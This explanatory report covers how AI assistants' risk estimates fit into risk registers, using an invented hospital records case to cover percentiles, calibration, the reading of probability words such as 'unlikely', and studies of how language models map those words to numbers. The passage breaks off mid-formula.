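# Reporting AI uncertainty in the formats risk managers and decision owners already use

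## Risk registers, decision owners and the two kinds of uncertainty an assistant reports

A risk register is a table in which an organisation lists the risks it has identified. Each row describes one risk, gives its estimated likelihood and impact, and records who is responsible for it and what that person intends to do. Some organisations express the estimates in words such as "likely", some as scores, and some as a range between two values. Full probability distributions are rarer. An organisation may also rate the evidence for an estimate as low, moderate or high.

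People now ask AI assistants to fill in these forms. An assistant here means a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude), alone or with search and other tools. Westergård (2025), in *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant*, built one for the Finnish company Inclus. It proposed merging duplicate risks, tidying descriptions and adding missing risks, and the staff who used it reported a more complete and accurate register. It also made things up, and Westergård concluded that a person must approve every change. Anyone who works from a register therefore needs to know which of the standard forms an assistant can fill in reliably.

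### What the register holds and who decides from it

The most widely used definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", comes from ISO's *Risk management* guidelines (2018), known as ISO 31000. ISO confirmed this second edition in 2023, so it remains in force. ISO has drafted a third edition to replace it, and comments on the draft closed on 1 March 2026.

Under this definition, a risk always relates to something the organisation wants. A late supplier is a risk to a hospital only because the hospital has planned around a date. The effect can also be welcome, since ISO counts any deviation from the expected. ISO defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in words or numbers. An organisation can therefore choose to record it as "likely", "4 out of 5" or "30%".

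One invented case illustrates every form. A hospital group is replacing its patient records system and plans to go live by 31 March. If the date slips, the group must pay to run the old and new systems side by side. It has set aside £2m for contingencies. The columns below follow the template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST wrote the template for cybersecurity, but Quinn, Ivy and colleagues note in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) that a similar one works for any type of risk.

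| Column | What it holds | The hospital group's entry |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number for referring to the risk | 14 |
| Priority | Its importance relative to other entries | High |
| Description | The scenario, from cause to harm | Supplier moves the data late, go-live slips past 31 March, the group runs two systems |
| Category | A theme for grouping similar risks | Suppliers |
| Likelihood | The chance of the scenario before any further response | 30% |
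| Impact | The consequence if nobody does anything more | About £1m |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | £0.3m |
| Response (type, cost and description, in three columns) | What the organisation will do and at what price | Hold a £2m contingency fund |
| Risk owner | Who is accountable for the risk | Programme director |
| Status | Where the matter stands | Open |

A row in the risk register has to be short, so the assumptions and reasoning behind it go into a separate document, the risk detail record, which should be at hand when someone questions the entry.

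In NIST's account, the people closest to each system write the entries. Higher levels of the organisation then merge the registers into a shorter, ranked list, which senior executives use to choose which risks to address and where to spend money. ISO's *Risk management* vocabulary (2021) defines the risk owner as whoever has the accountability and authority to manage the risk. The risk owner may not be the person who decides on the money. In the hospital group, the programme director owns the risk of a late go-live, but the finance director must decide whether £2m is enough. The finance director is the decision owner, the person who must act on the estimate and answer for the result.

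*The Orange Book Management of Risk* (2025), which is UK government guidance, asks the accounting officer (the senior executive of a public body) to check that risk information is good enough for effective decisions. It also advises that risk reports to decision-makers should set out the limits of the evidence and analysis. An assistant that gives an estimate without stating any of these limits falls short of that advice, however good the estimate is.

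Assistants can also fill register columns that don't hold estimates, such as the risk owner. Marchetti, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model-based Method for Standardizing Heterogeneous Risk Registers*, converted five registers, with 110 entries in all, into a common layout with about 90% accuracy. Fixed rules handled the existing scores. The language model filled gaps, and where a row had no risk owner, it inferred one from the description. The inferred owner is a plausible label, but someone at the organisation still has to appoint the person who will be accountable.

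### Probability, percentiles and calibration

A probability is the chance of an event, given as a number from 0% to 100%. The hospital group's project has a 30% chance of slipping past 31 March, which means that about three in ten projects in the same position would slip.

The cost of a late go-live is an amount, so the assistant should report it in percentiles. A percentile is the value that the true amount has a stated chance of falling below. If go-live slips, the extra cost has a P10 of £0.33m, a P50 of £1.0m and a P90 of £3.0m. This means the cost has a 10% chance of being below £0.33m, a 50% chance of being below £1.0m and a 10% chance of being above £3.0m. It should fall between the P10 and the P90 in 80% of slips.

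A distribution gives the chance of every possible value, and the three percentiles are points on it. Of 100 slips like this one, 10 would cost less than £0.33m, 40 between £0.33m and £1.0m, 40 between £1.0m and £3.0m, and 10 more than that. The range above £1.0m is much wider than the range below it. Costs are often distributed this way because they cannot fall below zero but have no fixed upper limit.

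Calibration is how closely stated chances match the frequency of outcomes. If an assistant gives 100 different events a 30% chance each and about 30 of them happen, its 30% is well calibrated. A single project cannot show this, because both a delay and an on-time launch are compatible with a 30% chance of delay. For some risks, even a long wait does not help. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models in place of panels of human experts, which are too slow and expensive for most organisations. It estimates quantities such as the chance that an attacker with given skills defeats a given defence. That chance is a rate under a set of assumptions, and the outcome of any one attack is compatible with a wide range of rates.

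An assistant is overconfident when its stated probabilities are more extreme, or its ranges narrower, than its results justify. An assistant that gives its answers a 90% chance of being correct but is right 70 times in 100 is overconfident. So is one whose 80% ranges contain the true value only half the time. A consistent tendency to rate risks high or low is a separate issue. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that five models gave 18 cybersecurity questions an average risk of 1.94, while human experts gave 3.60. That gap alone does not show who was right.

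### What "about £1m" leaves out

Suppose the finance director asks the assistant what a late go-live would cost, and it answers "about £1m". The £2m fund would then look twice as large as it needs to be.

The answer is a fair report of the P50. It would be just as fair if the P10 were £0.9m and the P90 £1.1m, and then the fund would indeed be generous. With the actual percentiles the position is different. The fund of £2m lies between the P50 and the P90, so somewhere between 10% and 50% of slips would cost more than the group has set aside. Multiplying by the chance of a slip gives the chance that the fund runs out:

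chance of a shortfall = 30% × (between 10% and 50%) = between 3% and 15%

In the worst tenth of slips, the shortfall is at least £1m. A full distribution would narrow the 3% to 15% range, but a finance director can weigh even this rough range against the price of a larger fund, which they couldn't do with "about £1m" alone.

It is also unclear whether £1m is the median extra cost over all outcomes or only over those in which go-live slips. There is a 70% chance that go-live does not slip and there is no extra cost, so the P50 over all outcomes is £0. The exposure rating in the register is £0.3m, which is 30% of £1.0m. That may help to rank this risk against others (though scoring grids have their own faults), but the group will hardly ever pay £0.3m. It will pay nothing or, in nine slips out of ten, more than £0.33m. The risk therefore has three defensible single figures, £0, £0.3m and £1.0m,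 and a decision owner given one of them without a label cannot tell what it measures.

### Two meanings of "how sure are you?"

The finance director may then ask the assistant how sure it is. This may be a question about the world, namely how far the cost could stray from £1m, which depends on how late the supplier will be and what each month of delay will cost. Or the finance director may want to know whether the answer is right, including whether the assistant found the current contract and read it correctly.

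A confidence score is the percentage chance a model gives that its own answer is right. *Confidence over Time* (2026) defines confidence as the probability that a specific response is correct, and distinguishes it from uncertainty in the data.

An assistant can be confident in its calculation while the outcome remains very uncertain. Suppose the hospital group's supplier has completed 20 earlier installations, some on time and one nine months late, and the assistant has the list. If asked for the P10, P50 and P90 of those delays, the assistant can calculate them and report 98% confidence that it did so correctly. That confidence may be justified, but the delay at this hospital could still be anywhere from nothing to most of a year. A reader who sees "98%" beside a cost estimate may well think the cost is nearly settled.

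Now the group asks what compensation the supplier owes for delay. The contract caps it, but the file holds two versions, one with a cap of £50,000 and one with £500,000. The assistant reports 60% confidence that the later version is the signed one. The cap is already fixed, so this uncertainty is not about chance, and a call to the legal department would resolve it.

A model can be certain that the probability of heads on a fair coin flip is 50%, even though nobody knows which side will land up. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no further information lets the model improve on that figure. The uncertainty was different before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the opening example in Fox and Ülkümen's *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (2011). Barack Obama called it "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was living there. Because he either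 was or was not, the odds measured what the intelligence agencies knew.

The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. A larger contingency fund, an earlier start or a tougher contract can help when a supplier may be late. None of these corrects a clause the assistant has misread, which requires checking the assistant's work. That check, in turn, doesn't make the supplier more likely to deliver on time.

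Ordinary English marks something close to this distinction, though not reliably. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, compared "I am 90% sure" with "there is a 90% chance". In two years of New York Times articles and in a series of experiments, people tended to use "sure" for things one could know and "chance" for things that seemed random. Listeners took "sure" to suggest reasoning about the particular case and "chance" to suggest a record of similar cases. In one of the paper's examples, "I am 80% sure that Aaron will finish the project on time" may rest on picturing the steps Aaron has to complete, while "there is an 80% chance" may rest on how often Aaron finishes on time.

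However, both sentences about Aaron are about the world, not about whether the speaker has misread a document. The wording of an assistant's answer is therefore weak evidence of which uncertainty it reports, and asking for each kind by name is safer. The experiments tested people, so they don't show whether changing the wording shifts a model's answer in the same way.

Researchers draw a similar distinction between "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance, and "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. These labels do not fit the hospital group's problem neatly, because the supplier's delay is partly luck and partly something the supplier's own project manager already suspects. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, shows that the same state can count as the most uncertain under one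 definition and the least uncertain under another. Plain descriptions, such as "how late the supplier will be" and "whether the contract was read correctly", avoid the dispute.

A confidence score is an estimate and can be wrong. The problem grows when an assistant works in many steps, such as finding the contract, reading it, looking up the supplier's record and calculating, because an early mistake carries through to the end. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that a single score at the end comes too late and is too coarse. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the models' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number.

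NIST's risk register template has columns for likelihood and impact but none for the chance that an entry is mistaken, so an assistant asked "how sure" it is has no obvious place to record the answer. If it puts its 98% confidence score in the likelihood column, a 30% risk of a late go-live will look nearly certain. The hospital group would do better to keep the 30% and the three cost percentiles in the row, and to put the confidence score in the risk detail record, next to the name of the document the assistant read.

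## How professionals read words such as "likely"

Many organisations would enter the hospital group's 30% chance of a late go-live as "unlikely". Like other probability words, such as "likely", "remote" or "a fair chance", it covers a band of chances, and readers differ on where the band begins and ends. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean about 10% and another about 40%. If a late go-live costs £1m, the first reader sees an exposure of £0.1m and the second £0.4m. Readers also shift the band depending on the topic and the severity of the event. Even if an assistant always used "unlikely" for the same chances, its readers would still interpret the word differently.

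### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which had worked on the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

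Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the meanings. They first listed 11 phrases with odds for each, but replaced the list with five bands because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would miss them. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct" in front of it.

Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the idea of an agreed vocabulary for probability. Kent called them "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians". They thought prose about world affairs could convey only a general sense of the odds, and one accused Kent of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent conceded that many readers are poets too and may miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word, and he dropped the idea.

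A footnote in the essay describes the hospital group's difficulty. A 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but on the scale it is "improbable" or "unlikely", and Kent expected those words to sound much more negative than the writer intended.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in a report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought people would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

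### Official scales

Several organisations now publish a table that gives each word a probability range, and researchers have tested three of these tables on readers. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the table used by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the table in ICD 203, the analytic standard of the US intelligence agencies. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested the table in NATO's intelligence doctrine.

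| Word | Kent, 1964 | IPCC, 2007 report | ICD 203, 2015 | NATO, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) likely | 87–99% | over 90% | 80–95% | over 90% |
| Likely | 63–87% | over 66% | 55–80% | 60–90% |
| About even | 40–60% | 33–66% | 45–55% | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | under 33% | 20–45% | 10–40% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 2–12% ("almost certainly not") | under 10% | 5–20% | under 10% |

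The IPCC and ICD 203 also have words for the extremes. "Remote" in ICD 203 means 1–5%, and "exceptionally unlikely" in IPCC reports means under 1%. Both have a separate confidence scale for the evidence behind a judgement.

A 30% chance is "unlikely" on all four scales, but a 57% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 and about even under the other three. Kent's bands leave gaps, so a 15% chance has no word at all. The IPCC's bands overlap, and a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues point out that a reader cannot easily tell whether the IPCC's "likely" stops at 90% or runs to 100%. (It runs to 100%.)

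An estimate can also span two terms. The hospital group's chance of overrunning its contingency fund is between 3% and 15%, which falls partly under "remote" and partly under "very unlikely" in ICD 203.

### What lay readers take the words to mean

All three experiments used lay volunteers. Budescu and colleagues recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences from the 2007 IPCC report, some of which the researchers had reworded to include negative terms. For each sentence, participants used a slider to mark the chance they thought the report's authors meant, then the lowest and highest chance the authors could have meant.

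Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, although the official band starts at 90%. A quarter of the participants put it below 70%. The median was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although "very unlikely" should mean less than 10%. Each person's readings were fairly consistent from one sentence to the next, but they differed widely from other people's. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change explained little of the difference.

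Wintle and colleagues asked 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, to put numbers on the probability words in eight statements from US intelligence reports. Among those with no numerical guide, 59% of best estimates fell inside the ICD 203 band. The ranges they gave matched the bands less well, with an average overlap of only 32%. For comparison, someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official band is 5–20%, would have an overlap of 53%, because the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19.

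Readings in the IPCC experiment had shifted towards 50%. In this experiment, readings of "likely" and "unlikely" shifted away from 50%, with average best estimates of 73% and 29%. When Wintle and colleagues asked about the words outside any report, the averages were 75% and 22%. A correction that pushed every reading away from 50% would therefore make some of them worse.

Mandel and Irwin tested 1,202 people in the United States and Canada, recruited online. Participants saw the NATO scale and then read a fictional forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians were "likely" or "unlikely" to survive (or, in another version, to die). Of those who saw the full scale and then a forecast in words alone, only 40% gave a best estimate inside the NATO band for the word they read. The median estimate was about 50% for both words.

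More than a third of the participants given only words answered within a point of 50%, which may have been a way of saying "don't know". About one in ten gave 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimates. Mandel and Irwin suspect these people do not translate such words into numbers at all. The word "half" in the forecast may have drawn some answers to 50%, but far fewer people gave that answer when the same forecast included numbers.

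### Topic, severity and negative wording

How people read a probability word depends partly on the event it describes. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, reports that one influence is how common they believe the event to be. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* describes earlier findings that people also read a higher probability into a word when the outcome is severe. These findings suggest that readers would take "unlikely" to mean a higher chance beside "patients' records are lost" than beside "training overruns by a day", even if the register's author meant 30% both times.

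Vague descriptions of events can also affect how people read "likely". Budescu and colleagues found that participants gave the word higher values in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea level rise of about 4 metres. The two sentences differed in other ways too, so vagueness may not be the only cause, but it is easy to reduce in a risk register by writing "go-live after 31 March" instead of "significant delay".

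Negative words are especially unreliable. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of readings (their spread around the average) was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, re-analysed the IPCC experiment and also found that negative wording made lay readings worse. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people most often linked "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never happen. For example, people took an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student had obtained, rather than one that a few had. This is a problem for a risk register, where many entries are serious events with a chance below 50%.

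Swapping "probable" for "likely" is less of a worry. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989) compared 18 expressions in three ways and found that the two words meant the same.

### Intelligence analysts and other professionals

The largest of these samples of working professionals comes from Kent's time. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. They assigned a probability to each expression on a list, in steps of ten percentage points. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers were within 10 points of the most common one.

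| Expression | Analysts: most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers: most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

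Professionals agreed reasonably well on the plainer words. Only the analysts rated "likely", and 83% of them placed it within 10 percentage points of 70%. There was no consensus on "possibly" or on "serious possibility", the phrase that had caused Kent trouble, for which most answers fell between 25% and 95%. The policy officers gave several expressions lower probabilities than the analysts did, so a warning could seem weaker to its reader than its writer intended.

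Wark's test was generous, since two people could be 20 points apart and still count as agreeing. The survey was also informal, and people who disliked putting numbers on words may not have replied. Even so, it suggests that shared working habits narrow the differences in how people read these words.

More recent work shows that some professionals interpret these words inconsistently. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, included 41 intelligence analysts in one of two experiments. They asked participants for a best estimate and for lower and upper bounds, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts gave inconsistent answers for "likely" and "unlikely", compared with over half of the lay participants. Training in a scale does not guarantee consistency either. Wintle and colleagues cite a study of weather forecasters who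 had learned to link certain phrases with specific numbers, yet translated them just as variably when the context changed.

Mandel and Irwin cite research showing that accountants tend to favour probability words, even though they work with figures all day. That research does not show whether two auditors mean the same thing by "probable" or "remote", and Wark's results for analysts cannot settle that question.

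*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies covering 145 terms. On average, readers took "rare" to mean 10% and "very likely" to mean 84%, but their interpretations varied widely both between and within studies. Those averages pool different groups of readers, so they are a poor guide to what one hospital's doctors mean by "rare".

None of these samples consisted of project managers. Wark's policy officers are probably the closest match to the hospital group's finance director, because they too had to decide what to do about estimates that other people had written.

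### A table, a number beside the word, or a number alone

The usual remedy is to publish a table of definitions. Alternatives are to print the number beside the word each time or to use the number alone. The three experiments with lay readers compared these formats, and the percentages below give the share of best estimates that fell inside the official band.

| Experiment | No number in the sentence | Number beside the word | Number alone |
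|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues (IPCC) | 47%, groups with and without a table combined | 59% | Not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues (ICD 203) | 59% without a table, 64% with one | 82% | Not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin (NATO) | 40%, after seeing the table | 69% | 69% |

The levels are comparable only within each row, because the tasks and the widths of the scales' bands differ from row to row.

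A published table achieved little, partly because many people did not look at it. Wintle and colleagues let one group open the ICD 203 table with a click, and 47% did so at least once, typically for two of the eight statements. Another group could see the band by holding the mouse over the word, but fewer than half reported doing so, although the instructions mentioned this. Average overlap with the official bands was 39% with the table and 40% with the mouse-over, compared with 32% with no guide. Among people who used the guides, it was 44% with the table and 49% with the mouse-over. Overlap rose to 66% when the band appeared in brackets after the word.

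Risk registers often use an ordered list of likelihood words without numbers. Mandel and Irwin tested such a list by removing the percentages from the NATO table for some participants. Participants who saw the full table gave ranges that overlapped more with the official bands (40% versus 33% on the researchers' own measure), but their best estimates did not differ significantly. Percentages that appear only in the table, and not in the register entry itself, therefore do little for the reader.

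Putting the number beside the word has the broadest support. Mandel and Irwin report that later studies by Budescu's team, one of them covering 24 countries and 17 languages, again found this format better. The order may also matter, according to an experiment described in the European Food Safety Authority's guidance, which compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". People were more inclined to think of outcomes at or beyond the end of the range when the word came first, whereas their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one when the number did.

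A range in brackets can still mislead if it only defines the word. If the hospital group writes "unlikely (20–45%)", the finance director may think that someone has studied the project and found a chance of 20–45%, when the estimate is 30% and the range is ICD 203's definition of "unlikely". In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the Wintle data, Mandel and Irwin suggest reporting ranges without words, so that a range can refer only to the analyst's own uncertainty. Budescu and colleagues prefer to keep the word but narrow its range to suit the event. The group could avoid the confusion by writing "30% (unlikely)".

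Mandel and Irwin found no gain in agreement from keeping the word alongside the number. Their results don't show that numbers remove disagreement, since about three in ten people who had just read a numerical range gave a best estimate outside it. Some of the error in these experiments must therefore come from inattention or a misunderstanding of the question, which no choice of words would fix.

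An organisation can also redraw the bands to match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this for both fields in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood the new tables better than the official ones. The benefit depends on how far the old bands were from common usage. Wintle and colleagues built similar bands from the public's readings of the words, and these were fairly close to the bands in ICD 203.

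### Do words avoid false precision?

Writers like to express probabilities in words. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9% of the probability forecasts used words, and several experiments in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. In Irwin and Mandel's own study, analysts were split about evenly between the two formats, while most lay readers preferred numbers. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative.

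Words are easier to produce than numbers. They also let several authors sign one sentence while disagreeing about the odds, as members of Kent's Board did. Budescu and colleagues see some value in this for the IPCC, but suspect that in many cases readers disagree more about what a word means than its authors disagree about the science.

Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts added numbers to their verbal estimates, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to using them. The head of the trial reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements.

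The more serious argument is that giving a number implies more precision than the forecaster has. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. If nothing else does, rounding both to "likely" should not reduce accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world events. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team funded by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers rounded each percentage to the middle of a band and checked how much worse the forecasts became.

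They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. The table shows the average percentage by which rounding worsened the score.

| Forecasters | Seven ICD 203 bands | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
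|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (each year's top 2%) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Three bands correspond to a low, medium and high scale, and two to phrases such as "we assess", which mean little more than "probably true". These coarse scales discard a good deal of what forecasters know. The ICD 203 scale does much better, and most forecasters lose little accuracy by using it. The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their scores were already close to zero, so a small absolute loss is a large relative one. Their median loss under ICD 203 was 1.7%.

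The position of the bands matters as much as their number. If the true chance is p and someone works with q instead, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is the amount that using the wrong number adds to the score. For a risk with a true chance of 1%, the first term is 0.0099. The middle of the lowest of seven equal bands is about 7%, and using it adds 0.0036, which makes the score about 36% worse. The middle of ICD 203's "remote" band is 3%, which adds only 0.0004, or 4%. In comments published by the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. A register that lists rare but severe risks therefore needs either numbers or narrow bands at the bottom of its scale.

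The data give some support to the worry about false precision. For forecasters outside the top group, rounding the most extreme estimates into seven equal bands slightly improved the median score, which suggests that they were overconfident. About three-quarters of the forecasters' estimates were multiples of 5%, so they rarely claimed precision to a single percentage point. On the average question, the researchers could detect a benefit from adding bands only up to about six bands. The threshold was above seven for 42% of questions, and the average superforecaster could use about 11 bands. One hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions, but education and numeracy made little difference after the researchers controlled for forecasting skill.

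The average forecast horizon was only 76 days, so the results may not hold for risks several years away. The forecasters were also volunteers, and none of them expressed their forecasts in words. The study instead assumed that a reader would take each word to mean the middle of its band, which favours words.

If the true chance in the hospital group's estimate is 30%, the first term of the formula is 0.21. A finance director who read "unlikely" as 32.5%, the middle of ICD 203's range, would have an expected score only 0.3% worse than with the true figure. Reading it as 22%, the average when Wintle and colleagues asked about the word without context, would make the score 3% worse. Reading it as 50%, as the typical participant did when Mandel and Irwin gave them only words, would make it 19% worse.

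## What AI models mean by the same words

When an assistant calls a late go-live "unlikely", the finance director needs to know what probability the word stands for. Researchers have tested this in three ways. In a word-to-number test, they give a model a word and ask for a probability. In a number-to-word test, they give it a probability and ask for a word. In an outcome test, they check how often the things it calls "likely" turn out to be true. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, it might always equate "likely" with 70%, much as people do, but use the word for statements that are right only half the time.

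### From word to number

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) put 17 probability words into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked five AI models how probable each event was. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. They compared the models' answers with those of 123 people in an earlier survey.

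GPT-4's median answer matched the human one for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but was 15 percentage points away for "likely" and 10 away for "probable" and "unlikely". Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from the researchers' own institute, reports that people took "likely" to mean about two-thirds and GPT-4 about four-fifths. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 words and GPT-4 on 12 (13 according to Ballon, who describes the version later published in npj Complexity). Although GPT-4 is the more capable model, GPT-3.5 was closer to human usage in most settings.

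Sentences about "he" or "she" made the GPT models' answers less varied. For some words, including "improbable", a model gave the same number for every sentence. Whether the sentence used "he" or "she" made almost no difference.

Translating the sentences into Chinese had a larger effect. Tang and colleagues found that both GPT models' medians for "highly likely" moved by 10 points. The median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4, perhaps because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". An organisation that merges risk registers from several countries can't assume that a translated word keeps its probability.

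Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found a much closer match between models and people. They gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11 words one at a time and outside any sentence. Each model answered ten times per word with a number from 0 to 100. They compared these answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had pooled from 20 studies of people.

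The models as a group ranked the words in the same order as people did, and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

The values for most of the remaining words were somewhat too high. The paper reports how far the values for each word and its opposite are from adding up to 100, and the size of the upward shift can be calculated from those figures.

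| Pair | People's total | Models' total | Average upward shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

Both positive and negative words shifted upwards, although the paper's abstract stresses the bias for negative words such as "unlikely". Negative words shifted 2.1 points more on average, but that difference could be due to chance, and Petridis and colleagues call it only suggestive.

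Asking for a short explanation made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. It also revealed some clear misunderstandings. In one trial, GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance.

### From number to word, and back again

Tang and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 chooses phrases to describe numerical data. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked which of five phrases, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", described the chance that the next specimen would be below 99. GPT-4 did better than random guessing on all four of the researchers' consistency measures, but it scored near-perfectly on one of them because it kept choosing the same phrase as the odds changed. Step-by-step reasoning clearly helped on only one measure.

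GPT-5.4, a more recent model, did far better at a similar task. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates and seven terms to choose from, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 chose the same term for the same input every time. Its choices were on average 8 percentage points from the middle of the range that experts assign to the term. For most of the other models, many of them small, the error was between 24 and 41 points. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood.

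Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then stated the probability in the prompt, so that the models no longer had to work it out from the 100 estimates. This did not improve the choice of words. The models evidently had trouble matching a known number to a term, a task that a table of definitions does without error.

In the round-trip test from the study by Petridis and colleagues, a model receives a number, such as 30, and names a word for it. In a separate query, the same model receives that word and gives a number. The error is the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials.

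| Model | Average round-trip error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

A model that answered 50 every time would have an average error of 25. The last two models had larger average errors, as did two other small models.

Some error is unavoidable because a model draws on a limited set of words. If it returns only k different numbers, its average error cannot fall below about 25/k points. GPT-5.4 returned nine, which gives a minimum of 2.8 points, so more than half of its 5.0-point average error came from its limited vocabulary. Gemma 4 8B's problem was inconsistency, as it typically produced about three different phrases when given the same number five times.

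A small round-trip error means only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 70% and read it back as 70% would have no round-trip error, but it would badly mislead its human readers.

### How often the answers marked "likely" are right

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, ignore what a model says a word means and look at its record. They had seven models answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge, with uncertainty phrases worked into the answers, and noted which answers were right. Their method, VOCAL, then finds the value for each phrase that best fits this record. It does so by minimising the average of

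−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

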